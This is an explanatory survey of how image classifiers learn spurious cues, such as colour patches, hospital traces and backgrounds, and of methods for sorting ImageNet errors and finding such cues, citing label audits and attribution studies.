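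The deep network used an unexpected cue for the aeroplane class. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border, which usually produces plain blue strips around an aeroplane. One group of heatmaps was bright on these strips, and the network's output changed strongly when the researchers changed the padding method. They had missed this when they earlier inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. The padding was not in the original photographs, so anyone looking for such cues has to inspect the images in the form the network receives.

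Ordinary web photographs contain cues of the same sort, such as a watermark on pictures of cartons or a feeder next to a hummingbird.

### Hospital traces in chest X-rays

A hospital's equipment and routines leave traces on its X-rays. A classifier can use these traces as a cue for disease because hospitals treat different patients. Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each, and 30% of the images from the first show pneumonia but only 2% of those from the second. Suppose also that a classifier recognises only the hospital and gives all images from the first a higher pneumonia score than those from the second.

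A common measure of such a classifier is the AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it, with ties counted as half. Of the 320 images with pneumonia, 300 come from the first hospital. Of the 1,680 without, 980 come from the second. The AUC is therefore

(300/320)(980/1680) + ½[(300/320)(700/1680) + (20/320)(980/1680)] ≈ 0.76,

although the classifier knows nothing about lungs. Within either hospital alone its AUC is 0.50, the value for guessing. Computing the AUC separately for each hospital would expose the shortcut, while a test on the pooled images would hide it.

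Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well networks trained at some hospitals work at others. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, 112,120 of them from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. They trained networks on different combinations of these sources and tested them at sites both inside and outside the training data. As their title indicates, performance varied. This design can show that a result from one hospital does not hold at another, but not, by itself, which property of the images is responsible, because patients, machines and labelling habits all differ between hospitals.

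The risk of spurious correlations is greatest when images of sick and healthy patients come from different collections. Any trace of the collection then predicts the diagnosis perfectly, and networks are good at detecting such traces, as Liu and He showed with web photographs. A frequently cited case is the 2021 study by DeGrave and others of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) lists it among examples of medical labels that correlate with how hospitals take and process images.

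### Colour patches, rulers and pen marks in skin images

The most thorough measurements come from skin cancer images. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive holds close-up photographs of skin lesions, some with a coloured oval patch beside the lesion for calibrating colours. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues retrieved 19,298 images of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021). The patch appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Earlier researchers had pointed this out, so Nauta and colleagues knew which cue to test.

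They used VGG16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and trained only its final layers on the skin images. The classifier called a lesion malignant when it assigned malignancy a probability of at least 0.4. They then removed the patch from benign test images and had a second network fill the hole with artificial skin. The classifier recognised 99.9% of these lesions as benign before the change and 78.8% afterwards. They also inserted a patch into 361 malignant test images, after excluding pictures in which it would have covered part of the lesion. The share of these lesions that the classifier detected as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

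They also checked whether the patch caused the large drops by hiding something important. When they filled the same area with artificial skin instead, the large drops did not occur, so the patch itself was responsible.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) misreports the result of this experiment. It cites Nauta and colleagues for the claim that a network that relies on the patch fails to detect 68% of malignant cases when the patch is absent. In the original paper, the classifier missed 69.5% of malignant cases when a patch was present and 11.4% when there was none.

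The original also slightly misdescribes its 69.5% figure as a share of the malignant images that the classifier had first got right. The figure is exactly the difference between 88.6% and 19.1%, so it must be a share of all 361 images. The classifier detected about 320 of them before the edit and about 69 after it, so it lost 78% of those it had first got right. No clinic missed these cancers, because every malignant image with a patch was an edited one.

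Inserted patches can lower a classifier's detection rate even if it has not learned them as a shortcut. Nauta and colleagues trained a second classifier after replacing every patch in the training images with artificial skin, so it could not learn to associate patches with benign lesions. Inserting patches still cut its detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suggest that the patches confuse this network because it has never seen anything like them. If so, the first classifier's drop to 19.1% combines the effects of the shortcut and of an unfamiliar object, and overstates the effect of the shortcut.

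Results from other networks vary. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) inserted patches into malignant ISIC images in the same way and found no effect on a ResNet-50. In a 2025 paper, they found a clear effect on a ResNet-18.

| Network | Malignant images detected, no patch | Malignant images detected, patch inserted |
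|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Nauta and colleagues | 88.6% | 19.1% |
| VGG16 trained without patches, Nauta and colleagues | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-50, Le and colleagues, 2023 | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| ResNet-18, Le and colleagues, 2025 | 57% | 37% |

The 2025 paper tested five networks, including two vision transformers, which split an image into small squares and relate them to one another. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 12% to 42%, and was 22% for ResNet-50, which had detected 65% of the malignant images with patches two years earlier. The two papers used different training settings and selections from the archive, and such details can evidently determine whether the patch matters.

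Low worst-group accuracy also reflects errors that the patch didn't cause. The ResNet-18 missed 43% of the malignant images without a patch, perhaps because its training data had more than seven benign images for every malignant one. The patch added a further 20 percentage points to the miss rate.

The evidence for rulers is weaker. Nauta and colleagues filled in random areas of images to check their editing method. In a small number of cases, this erased a ruler's markings, and the predicted probability of cancer dropped. They interpreted this as a possible second bias, since rulers appear more often next to malignant lesions in the archive. Surgeons' pen marks may be another source of bias. Le and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Winkler and others had reported in 2019 that a melanoma classifier with nearly 100% accuracy was sensitive to these marks, which are common around suspicious lesions.

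A single archive can therefore contain several cues, in different places and in different images. Achara and colleagues started from this problem in 2026 when they audited networks on chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin images, as well as on CelebA and Waterbirds. They object that SpRAy groups heatmaps without showing which groups involve a shortcut, and that methods which average over a whole dataset blur cues whose position varies. The horse tag would be an example of such a cue, because it formed separate groups in upright and wide pictures.

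The method compares three networks: the one under audit, one that predicts the suspected attribute, and one that predicts the true label after training on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced. For each image, it divides the networks' heatmaps into a grid and ranks the cells. It then measures how closely the audited network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after subtracting what the balanced network explains. Cells that contribute to this match count as evidence of a shortcut, and the method groups images with similar patterns.

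In each dataset they found several such groups, with different error rates, in both convolutional networks and transformers. To check the maps, they hid the regions that the method had attributed to the real task, and accuracy dropped substantially. However, the method needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it can only locate cues that are already known.

### Built cases and a legend

Some popular examples can't be used to estimate how often shortcuts arise by accident. One is the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and others, who published it in 2016, wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", though people sometimes describe it as a mishap. They wanted to know whether people would notice the flaw when shown an explanation of its answers, and almost all of them did.

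The story of the tank detector is older and less well supported. In it, an army, usually the US Army, trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network seems to work perfectly, but then someone realises that it has learned to recognise the weather instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, found none that leads back to a primary source.

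The versions also contradict one another. The cue is cloud cover in some, the angle of the shadows in another, and how the film was developed in the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's version. In one telling, the network passes a test on 100 new photographs and fails only at the Pentagon. In another, it fails on the first new photographs it gets. The earliest full version in the collection dates from 1992, and two related anecdotes go back to the 1960s. The essay traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference that decade. His question was about research whose training photographs did not actually have the problem. The story is too inconsistent to use as evidence, though the lack of a source doesn't prove that nothing like it ever happened.

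Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, later recreated the story. They took a version of CLIP, a network that had already learned from captioned web images, and trained it on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It perfectly separated the training pictures that they show, but it did not clearly separate similar pictures in which the link between brightness and tanks was weaker. They give no accuracy figures, so the experiment shows that the failure in the legend is possible, but not how severe it would be.

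The table ranks the cases by how directly researchers tested the cue, and puts the built case and the legend last.

| Case | Origin of the cue | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patch, skin lesions | Found in the archive | Patch inserted and removed, with a control for the covered area | Detection fell from 88.6% to 19.1% in one network, and not at all in another |
| Source tag, horses | Found in the photographs | Tag cut out of horse pictures and added to a car | Horse score fell, and the car became a "horse" |
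| Padding, aeroplanes | Created when preparing the images | Different padding | Strong change in output, no error rate |
| Location, wild animals | Found in the photographs | New locations, with and without cropping | Error more than doubled, but the background was not isolated |
| Hospital, pneumonia | Found in the X-rays | Comparison across three institutions | Performance varied, but the comparison does not identify a cue |
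| Snow, huskies and wolves | Built on purpose | Explanations shown to people | Almost all of them noticed the snow |
| Weather, tanks | Legend, later recreated | None in the original story | No primary source |

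## Sorting the errors before looking for a cause

In the documented cases, researchers knew or suspected that a spurious cue was influencing the classifier. A list of errors doesn't show whether such a cue caused them, and most errors have another explanation. The label may be wrong, the classifier may have named a second object in the picture, or the two classes may look almost the same. Ruling these out first saves work, because an experiment with backgrounds cannot explain an error caused by a wrong label. Researchers have developed this way of sorting errors mainly on ImageNet.

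### Wrong labels and images with several objects

The makers of ImageNet searched the web for each class name, then asked people whether each image contained the named object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many wrong labels to this question. Annotators saw only one proposed label at a time, so they could accept a picture in which the named object was one of several, or a picture of a similar object from another class. Non-experts also cannot be expected to tell apart ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier.

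The most complete check of the 50,000 validation images is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, made from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every ImageNet object that a person notices on first viewing, with suggestions from several models. Their results divide the images as follows:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
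|---|---|---|
| One class, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows cover wrong labels, which make up about 12% of the total. In the second row, the label is right but incomplete. For example, one picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. These are all ImageNet classes, but a classifier that predicts "desk" is marked wrong under the original label.

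Earlier audits found a smaller share of images with several classes. ReaL, the relabelling published with *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), found them in 14.9% of the validation set, against 33.3% in ReImageNet. The audits also differ on individual images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compares the published corrections. More than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the images, but only 33% of the validation images had the same labels in every study that reviewed them. Errors also cluster in certain classes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a review with ecologists of 13,450 images, mostly of wild animals, in which 12% of the labels were wrong overall and more than 90% in some classes.

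Audits now cover other collections too. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) combined vision-language models, which process images and text together, with human checks to find wrong and missing labels in six widely used test sets.

Wrong labels are much more common among a classifier's errors than among images in general. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this with ReImageNet, leaving out the 2% of images on which its annotators were unsure. Of the remaining labels, 11.1% were wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in a test group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single class.

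By these figures, a wrongly labelled image is about 3 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be counted as an error for the ResNet-50, and about 12 times as likely to be counted as an error for all 66 classifiers. Running a few other classifiers on a misclassified image is therefore an easy way to decide which labels to check first. An error they all make doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because classifiers trained on the same images can learn the same shortcut.

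Language models that accept images can help check labels, but they miss many of the wrong ones. Guo used two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. On images that a set of classifiers had got wrong, 86% of the labels both models rejected were in fact wrong, and these made up 68% of all the wrong labels. On random images the figures were 68% and 47%. On a sample from ImageNet-A, a collection of clear pictures chosen because classifiers got them wrong, the two models caught only one of about 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

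A wrong label can also hide a mistake. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. In 2,972 of them, the annotators found ImageNet objects but not the one the original label names. The paper's accuracy figures imply that EVA-02, a strong network trained on ImageNet, gave the original label on about 1,800 of these images, or 61%. An error list based on the original labels would omit all 1,800. One likely reason EVA-02 repeats the wrong labels is that the training set contains the same kinds of labelling errors. For example, the "canoe" class contains many kayaks in the training set and only kayaks in the validation set.

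The new labels can also be wrong or incomplete. In the same paper, annotators rechecked images for which the answer from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, differed from their careful relabelling. In about half of these cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to theirs.

### The mistakes that remain after relabelling

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a vision transformer with three billion weights on 20,000 validation images for which earlier experts had listed several acceptable labels. The network made 676 mistakes by those lists, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand. By the original labels, it was wrong on 10.5% of the full validation set, which would be about 2,100 mistakes in a typical sample of 20,000.

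Five reviewers then examined the 676. Where the network had given an answer that no earlier model had given, all five judged it separately and discussed any disagreement. Some answers took research. The network had called an ordinary-looking yellow car a taxi, and the panel confirmed this by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up its taxis. In the end, the reviewers judged 298 of the 676 answers correct or unclear, or found a fault in the label. They sorted the other 378 into four types:

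| Type | Mistakes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar classes | 242 | 64.0% | Wall clock called "sundial" |
| Object whose class is not on the list | 54 | 14.3% | Chinchilla called "hamster" |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 13.8% | Desk with mouse and monitor called "desktop computer", with no computer in view |
| Unusual example of its class | 30 | 7.9% | Stove called "hamper" |

The shares were similar for a second network and for a sample of newly collected images, with spurious correlations at 12.9% and 15.1% respectively. The 52 make up 7.7% of the original 676 apparent mistakes and about 2.5% of the estimated 2,100.

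Even these 52 errors are only suspected spurious correlations. The reviewers counted a mistake as one if the predicted object was not plausibly in the image but the surroundings might have suggested it, or if the prediction bore no resemblance to the true class. The second condition includes errors whose cause is unknown, and the reviewers did not edit any images to test whether a particular cue caused a mistake.

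For some of the 52, the reviewers looked up the ten most similar training images, which is an easy way to get a first idea of the cause. The network labelled one picture of dishes "dishwasher". Eight of its ten nearest neighbours showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view, so the network had learned from the training labels that dishes mean "dishwasher". Another picture showed a hammer standing upright outdoors, which the network called a shovel. All ten neighbours were shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors. The pose and the setting are both plausible cues, and it is impossible to tell from the neighbours which one mattered.

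Most confused pairs of classes occurred only once or twice, and the most frequent ones five times, so correcting the data for a handful of pairs would leave most of the errors in place.

### Rules that sort errors automatically

A review like this requires experts and must be repeated for every new network. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) turns the review into a series of rules and applies them to 962 classifiers. The rules assign an error that fits several types to the least serious one, so their order matters.

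The first two rules remove answers that are not really wrong. The first accepts an answer that means the same as the label or names a broader class that includes it. For example, "tusker", an animal with tusks, is right for an African elephant, though not every tusker is an African elephant. The second accepts any labelled object in the image, and it accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors under the original labels.

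The third rule covers classes that are nearly alike. The researchers reviewed all 1,000 classes by hand and formed 161 groups, or superclasses, whose members an untrained person could reasonably confuse. The groups contain 2 to 31 classes each, with a median of 4, and 74 classes belong to no group. Mistaking a class for another in the same group counts as a fine-grained error. This rule accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on organisms and up to 50% of those on artefacts (objects made by people).

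The fourth rule looks for an object whose true class is missing from ImageNet, and it works in three steps:

1. Find the ten training images most similar to the misclassified one, using CLIP's representations of the images. If none of their labels shares a superclass with the classifier's answer, stop.
2. Collect candidate names related to that answer, both from its superclass and from WordNet. Some are ImageNet classes and some are not.
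3. Let CLIP score the candidates. If the best one is not an ImageNet class, the true class is missing.

For example, one classifier predicted "bicycle-built-for-two" for a picture labelled "suit". Four of the ten similar images had labels from the same superclass, and the best candidates were "safety bicycle", "ordinary bicycle", "velocipede" and "bicycle". None of these is an ImageNet class. ImageNet has classes for mountain bikes and tandems but no general bicycle class, so the classifier can at best choose a similar class for any other bicycle.

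The researchers found no automatic test for unusual examples, such as a whistle that looks like a perfume bottle, so they reused the list of images that the 2022 panel had marked. For a new dataset, someone would have to make such a list.

The rule for spurious correlations comes only after the earlier steps. It flags an error when the wrong answer and one of the true labels often appear together in other images. To find such pairs, Peychev and colleagues went through the ReaL labels of images outside their test set. The 6,622 images with more than one label yielded 13,090 pairs. After they dropped pairs from the same superclass and pairs that occurred only once, 1,019 different pairs remained. In one flagged image, a person wears a ski mask in front of mountains, and the classifier answers "ski" although there are no skis.

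For the best models, this rule explained up to 15% of the errors on artefacts, making it the second largest source of those errors. Its share rose on artefacts as models became more accurate, but stayed roughly constant on organisms. Errors that fit no rule count as unexplained failures.

### How far to trust the co-occurrence rule

The figure of 15% depends on whether the rule finds the right errors. Peychev and colleagues ran their rules on the same 378 mistakes that the panel of 2022 had sorted, which makes a direct comparison possible:

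| Type | Panel | Rules | Same verdict from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly alike | 242 | 224 | 192 |
| Missing class | 54 | 49 | 20 |
| Unusual example | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 31 | 7 |
| Unexplained | – | 62 | – |

The rules and the panel agreed on 73.1% of the errors, excluding the unexplained ones, but most of this agreement comes from the nearly alike classes. The co-occurrence rule flagged 31 errors. Only 7 of these were among the 52 that the panel had called spurious, and the panel gave the other 24 a different explanation. On the second network, the rule flagged 22 errors, and 8 of them were among the 32 that the panel had called spurious.

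Part of the mismatch comes from the order of the rules, because earlier rules had already assigned 22 of the 52 errors to a less serious type. Another 23 got past those rules but matched no pair on the list. The panel can also be wrong. Peychev and colleagues looked again at the 85 errors that the rules and the panel had explained differently, and found the panel's choice clearly better in only 32. However, they were judging their own method, and they did not say how many of the 32 concerned spurious correlations. The 15% is best read as the share of errors that match a list of pairs. The true share of errors due to cues could be higher or lower.

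It could be higher because the rule misses many cues. It detects only those that are themselves ImageNet classes and that an annotator has labelled, which includes mountains, lakesides and seashores but not watermarks, playgrounds or green pastures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which collects 124 spurious correlations found in vision-language models, lists co-occurring objects as only one category, alongside background context, the most eye-catching object in a scene, and physical properties such as texture. The list of pairs is probably also incomplete, since ReaL records several classes in fewer than half as many images as ReImageNet does.

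The rule also leaves out errors caused by a missing cue. If a classifier fails on a cow because there is no grass, the image may contain no second object to form a pair. Peychev and colleagues excluded this case on purpose.

The order of the rules hides further cases. Mountain bike and tricycle are in the same superclass, so an error between them counts as fine-grained even if a playground in the background caused it. That label describes how similar the classes are without explaining why the classifier chose the wrong one. Envelope and carton are in different superclasses, so an error between them would go on to the later rules. Giving each error the mildest explanation is reasonable when measuring how serious a model's errors are, but it can end the search for causes too early.

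The true share could also be lower, because co-occurrence does not show that the second object caused the answer. The verdict on the ski mask would have been the same even if a long, thin shape in the picture had led the classifier to "ski". Only changing the image, such as by removing the mountains, can show which explanation is right.

### An order of checks

The computing takes little time per model. Peychev and colleagues needed six days on one graphics card to collect the predictions of all 962 models and about half a day to apply the rules, or roughly nine minutes and 45 seconds per model in total. Human judgement takes more effort, so it makes sense to use it on as few images as possible.

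1. **Is the label wrong?** For ImageNet's validation images, ReImageNet and ReaL answer this at no cost, and a person needs to look only where they disagree. On other data, someone has to look at each misclassified image, starting with those that several classifiers get wrong. Even a careful look misses some errors. Guo's annotator marked 28% of the images unclear and missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a control set.
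2. **Does the answer name another object in the picture?** The same look settles this, so it costs nothing extra.
3. **Is the true class missing from the list?** A person who knows the list can often tell at once. The automatic version needs a search for similar training images and a set of superclasses. The repair is to add a class or let the classifier decline to answer.
4. **Are the two classes nearly alike?** For a single pair, it is enough to read the definitions and compare some training images. For a whole dataset, someone has to group the classes by hand once. These errors should stay on the list for the cue tests.
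5. **Is the example unusual?** This takes a comparison with other training images of the true class and a person's judgement, because no reliable automatic test exists.
6. **Could a cue be responsible?** Looking up pairs of classes and the nearest training images is quick, but it only produces suspects. Testing a suspect means editing images or collecting new ones. This is the most expensive check, and the earlier ones leave far fewer images that need it.

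## Finding the cues a classifier may be using

Once someone has ruled out the other explanations for an error, the next step is to list the cues that might have caused it, since only cues on the list can be tested. Methods for finding these cues differ in what they require and which cues they miss.

| Method | What it needs | When it misses a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Counting what appears with each class | Labels for backgrounds and second objects | Nobody has labelled the cue |
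| Inspecting units of the representation | A network with interpretable units, and people to judge images | The cue has no clear place in the image, or affects units that nobody inspected |
| Grouping the errors | Many errors, and a model that links images to text | The cue gives the right answer on the available images |
| Tracing an error to training images | The training images and the network's weights | People do not see what the training images have in common |
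| Heatmaps | Usually the network's weights | The cue is absent from the image, or is hard to see, such as blur |

### Counting what appears with each class

The simplest method is to compare how often a possible cue appears with each class in the training data. If a classifier mistakes class A for class B, the first cues to check are those that appear more often with B than with A. This comparison would immediately reveal the colour patch in the skin images, because it appears only with benign lesions. However, few datasets have labels for such cues.

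A classifier does not necessarily use every correlation in its training data. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, studied classifiers for 40 facial attributes, trained on CelebA. They altered photographs until one classifier's score fell, then checked whether the other classifiers' scores also changed, which would suggest that the classifiers used the same features.

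The labels "male" and "big nose" often occur together in the training data, and the classifiers' predictions show the same link, but image changes that lowered one score had little effect on the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly linked in the labels, yet changes that lowered one score had a strong effect on the other. Counting how often labels occur together would therefore have flagged the first pair and missed the second.

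### Inspecting units of the representation

Researchers can also start from a trained network and look at what each unit, or entry of the representation, responds to. In ordinary networks this is often hard to tell. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to mislead it, tends to produce units that respond to things people can recognise. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, used this to look for cues in six steps:

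1. Run the training images through an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and record its 2,048 units.
2. For each class, calculate how much each unit adds to the class score on average, and keep the five units that add the most.
3. For each of these units, collect the five images that activate it most, a heatmap of each, and a copy of each altered to activate the unit more strongly.
4. Ask five people whether the unit responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them choose a separate object or the background, count what it responds to as a cue.
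5. Take the 65 training images of the class that activate the unit most, and use their heatmaps to mark where the cue is.
6. Add noise to the marked areas and measure how much the accuracy of the network under study falls.

Step 2 relies on the score of class k being a weighted sum of the units. Unit j adds wₖⱼh̄ⱼ to that score on average, where h̄ⱼ is the unit's average value over the training images that the network assigns to class k. Singla and Feizi chose not to select units by how well the units predicted errors, because a cue that leads to the right answer on every available image would not appear among the errors.

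The altered copies in step 3 help when a heatmap is ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

Singla and Feizi applied the method to 232 ImageNet classes, which gave 1,160 class-unit pairs. The annotators judged that the unit responded to a cue in 160 of these pairs, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units responded to cues. To check step 5, the researchers showed people the strongest and weakest of the 65 images for each cue. For 152 of the 160 cues, most people agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both.

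The noise lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.5 percentage points for "band aid" when it covered fingers, and by 32.3 points for "plate" when it covered food. For "drake", a male duck, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points with noise on cues such as water, but by at most 4.6 points with noise on parts of the bird. The marked areas are approximate, so noise meant for a cue may also reach the object.

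Units that matter to both of the confused classes are especially useful for diagnosis. Singla and Feizi found that tree branches were a shared cue for "titi", a monkey, and "junco", a bird. Units can also be ranked for a single error, which helps because an average over a whole class can hide a cue that affects only a few images. If the classifier answers B instead of A for an image x, unit j adds (w_Bj − w_Aj)hⱼ(x) to B's lead over A, so sorting the units by this amount shows which to inspect first.

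The method inspects only five units per class, and the fourth and fifth contained more cues than the first three, so lower-ranked units probably contain others. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss properties without a clear location, such as a person's gender or race. A cue may also be spread over several units, so some researchers study combinations of units called class-wise neural principal components.

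### Ranking images by the strength of the cue

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the inspection to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They annotated 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit and judged 630 of them spurious, spread over 357 classes. They then used these units to sort the images of each class by how strongly its cues were present. The "spuriosity" of an image x for class c is

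(1/|S(c)|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where the sum runs over S(c), the set of units that respond to cues for the class. Here rᵢ(x) is the value of unit i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over images of the class. A value of 2 means that the cue units are on average two standard deviations above their usual level. Otters in rippling water rank high, and otters on land rank low. The low end of the ranking therefore supplies images without the usual cue, which would otherwise be hard to collect.

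To measure how much the cues matter, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class. They did this for 89 models, and all of them did worse on the images without the cues, with accuracy 10% to 30% lower. Versions of CLIP used without further training did better on these images than the overall pattern predicted, and adversarially trained networks did worse. (The paper's introduction describes the two the other way round.)

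Most models had large gaps for the same classes. Across pairs of models, the per-class gaps had an average correlation of 0.69, and the variance across classes was 3.1 times the variance across models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's reliance on cues depends far more on its training data than on how it was trained.

The evidence for this conclusion is less direct than it seems. All the models except the CLIP versions had the same training data, so the study mostly shows that different training methods lead to weaknesses in the same classes. The study also tested every model on the same 20 images per class, so a few difficult or mislabelled images could create a similar gap in all the models even if none of them relied on a cue.

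In 15.7% of the classes studied, the gap was negative, which means that models did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was on average 54.2% lower on the images where the cue, the body of a car, was strongest, evidently because the cue led models to answer with a type of car instead. Such conflicts arise easily because 63.8% of the cues were core features of another class. Flowers, for example, are a cue for the monarch butterfly and a core feature of the daisy.

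A negative gap can also indicate a problem with the labels. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked. Before attributing an error in such a class to a cue, it makes sense to check whether the classifier has named a second object that is in the image.

The method also works on new datasets without another round of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues kept the ImageNet network's representation fixed and fitted only a new last layer, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, this uncovered units that responded only to the background. On CelebA, it suggested a link between brown skin and the label "brown hair", a cue that earlier work had not focused on. A classifier that used this cue would probably fail on people with brown skin and blond hair.

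### Grouping the errors and describing them

Other methods start from the errors and look for something that many of them share. Slice discovery is the search for slices, which are subsets of images on which a classifier does badly. *Domino* (2022) first represents the images with a network trained on both images and text. It then fits a mixture model, a statistical method that divides data into overlapping groups, using both the similarity of the images and the classifier's errors. Because the network also represents text, the method can suggest a description for each group.

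*Domino* needs only the classifier's predictions, not its weights, so it can be used on commercial models. The paper reports that the methods still need improvement on slices with low "strength".

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) uses a captioning model to describe misclassified images and treats frequent keywords in the captions as candidate biases. A second model then scores how well each keyword matches the misclassified images, and high-scoring keywords tended to mark stronger biases. The method can only find cues that appear in the captions, which are unlikely to mention a faint watermark or the way an image was resized.

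A keyword also does not explain why the classifier fails. The paper calls any attribute a bias if images with that attribute are often misclassified. "Illustration" could qualify because the training set contains few illustrations, even if the classifier does not associate them with any other class.

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes missing associations from misleading ones. In a missing association, a pattern that could occur in a class is absent from its training images, as when none of the cats are black. In a misleading association, a pattern occurs much more often with another class, as when most dogs in the training set are on grass and the classifier then calls a cat on grass a dog. Fixing a missing association calls for more varied images of the true class, while fixing a misleading one may also call for changes to the images of the other class.

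Their software helps a person tell the two apart. The user compares images from different kinds of error, marks regions that show a suspicious pattern, and sees how strongly the pattern is associated with each class. For envelopes called cartons, the natural comparison would be with correctly classified envelopes and with real cartons.

All these methods need enough errors to work with. A single misclassified bicycle does not form a group, and a cue that gives the right answer throughout the test set leaves no errors to analyse. A slice also does not show whether its errors come from one cue, from several, or from a lack of evidence for the right class, as Achara and colleagues point out. For example, a group described as "bicycles in a park" may really be a group of small, distant bicycles.

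### Tracing an error to training images

When there is only one error to explain, it may be possible to find the training images that contributed to it. The quick way is to look up the training images most similar to the misclassified one, as Vasudevan and colleagues did for the hammer called a shovel. But those images did not necessarily affect the answer. Training-data attribution tries to measure how much each training image affected it.

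Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use gradients for this. They calculate how the network's weights would change to reduce the loss on a training image, and how they would change to reduce the loss on the test image. The attribution score is the cosine of the angle between these two directions:

S = cos(∇ℓ(training image), ∇ℓ(test image)),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. If S is positive, another small training step on the training image should improve the result on the test image. If it is negative, the step should make the result worse. For a misclassified image, the training images with the most negative scores are therefore the main suspects.

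The score does not show which part of a training image matters, so Bacha and George also calculate how a small change in each of the image's pixels would affect S. This gives a heatmap, which they average over 50 noisy copies of the image to make it less patchy.

In one example, a network fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC photographs classified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a picture of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a picture with both a dog and a sheep. The heatmap highlighted the dog in both. The first image suggests that the error came from the likeness between the animals, while the second suggests that it came from training on a picture with two objects. Neither shows that a background was responsible.

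The researchers also tested whether the highlighted pixels matter in training. For each of 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 training and test images, they kept only some of the training image's pixels and performed one training step. When they kept between 10% and 60% of the pixels, keeping the most highlighted ones reduced the loss on the test image significantly more than keeping randomly chosen ones. This supports the heatmaps for a single step, but a network's final behaviour depends on many thousands of steps.

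Influence functions, an older attribution method, estimate how the result would change if one training image counted slightly more. They gave less satisfactory results in Bacha and George's experiments, in line with earlier reports that they rank the same unusual or mislabelled training images highest for many different test images.

### What heatmaps show and when they fail

A heatmap shows which parts of a test image contributed to a classifier's answer. Some methods calculate it from gradients, and others hide parts of the image and record how the score changes. Heatmaps are most useful when the cue is visible and separate from the object, like the source tag in the horse pictures. If the highlighted area covers the object, the heatmap does not show whether the classifier used the object's shape, colour or texture.

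A heatmap can also look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. Bacha and George cite a 2018 study in which Adebayo and others replaced a network's weights with random ones. Some heatmap methods still produced similar maps, probably because they mainly traced edges in the image.

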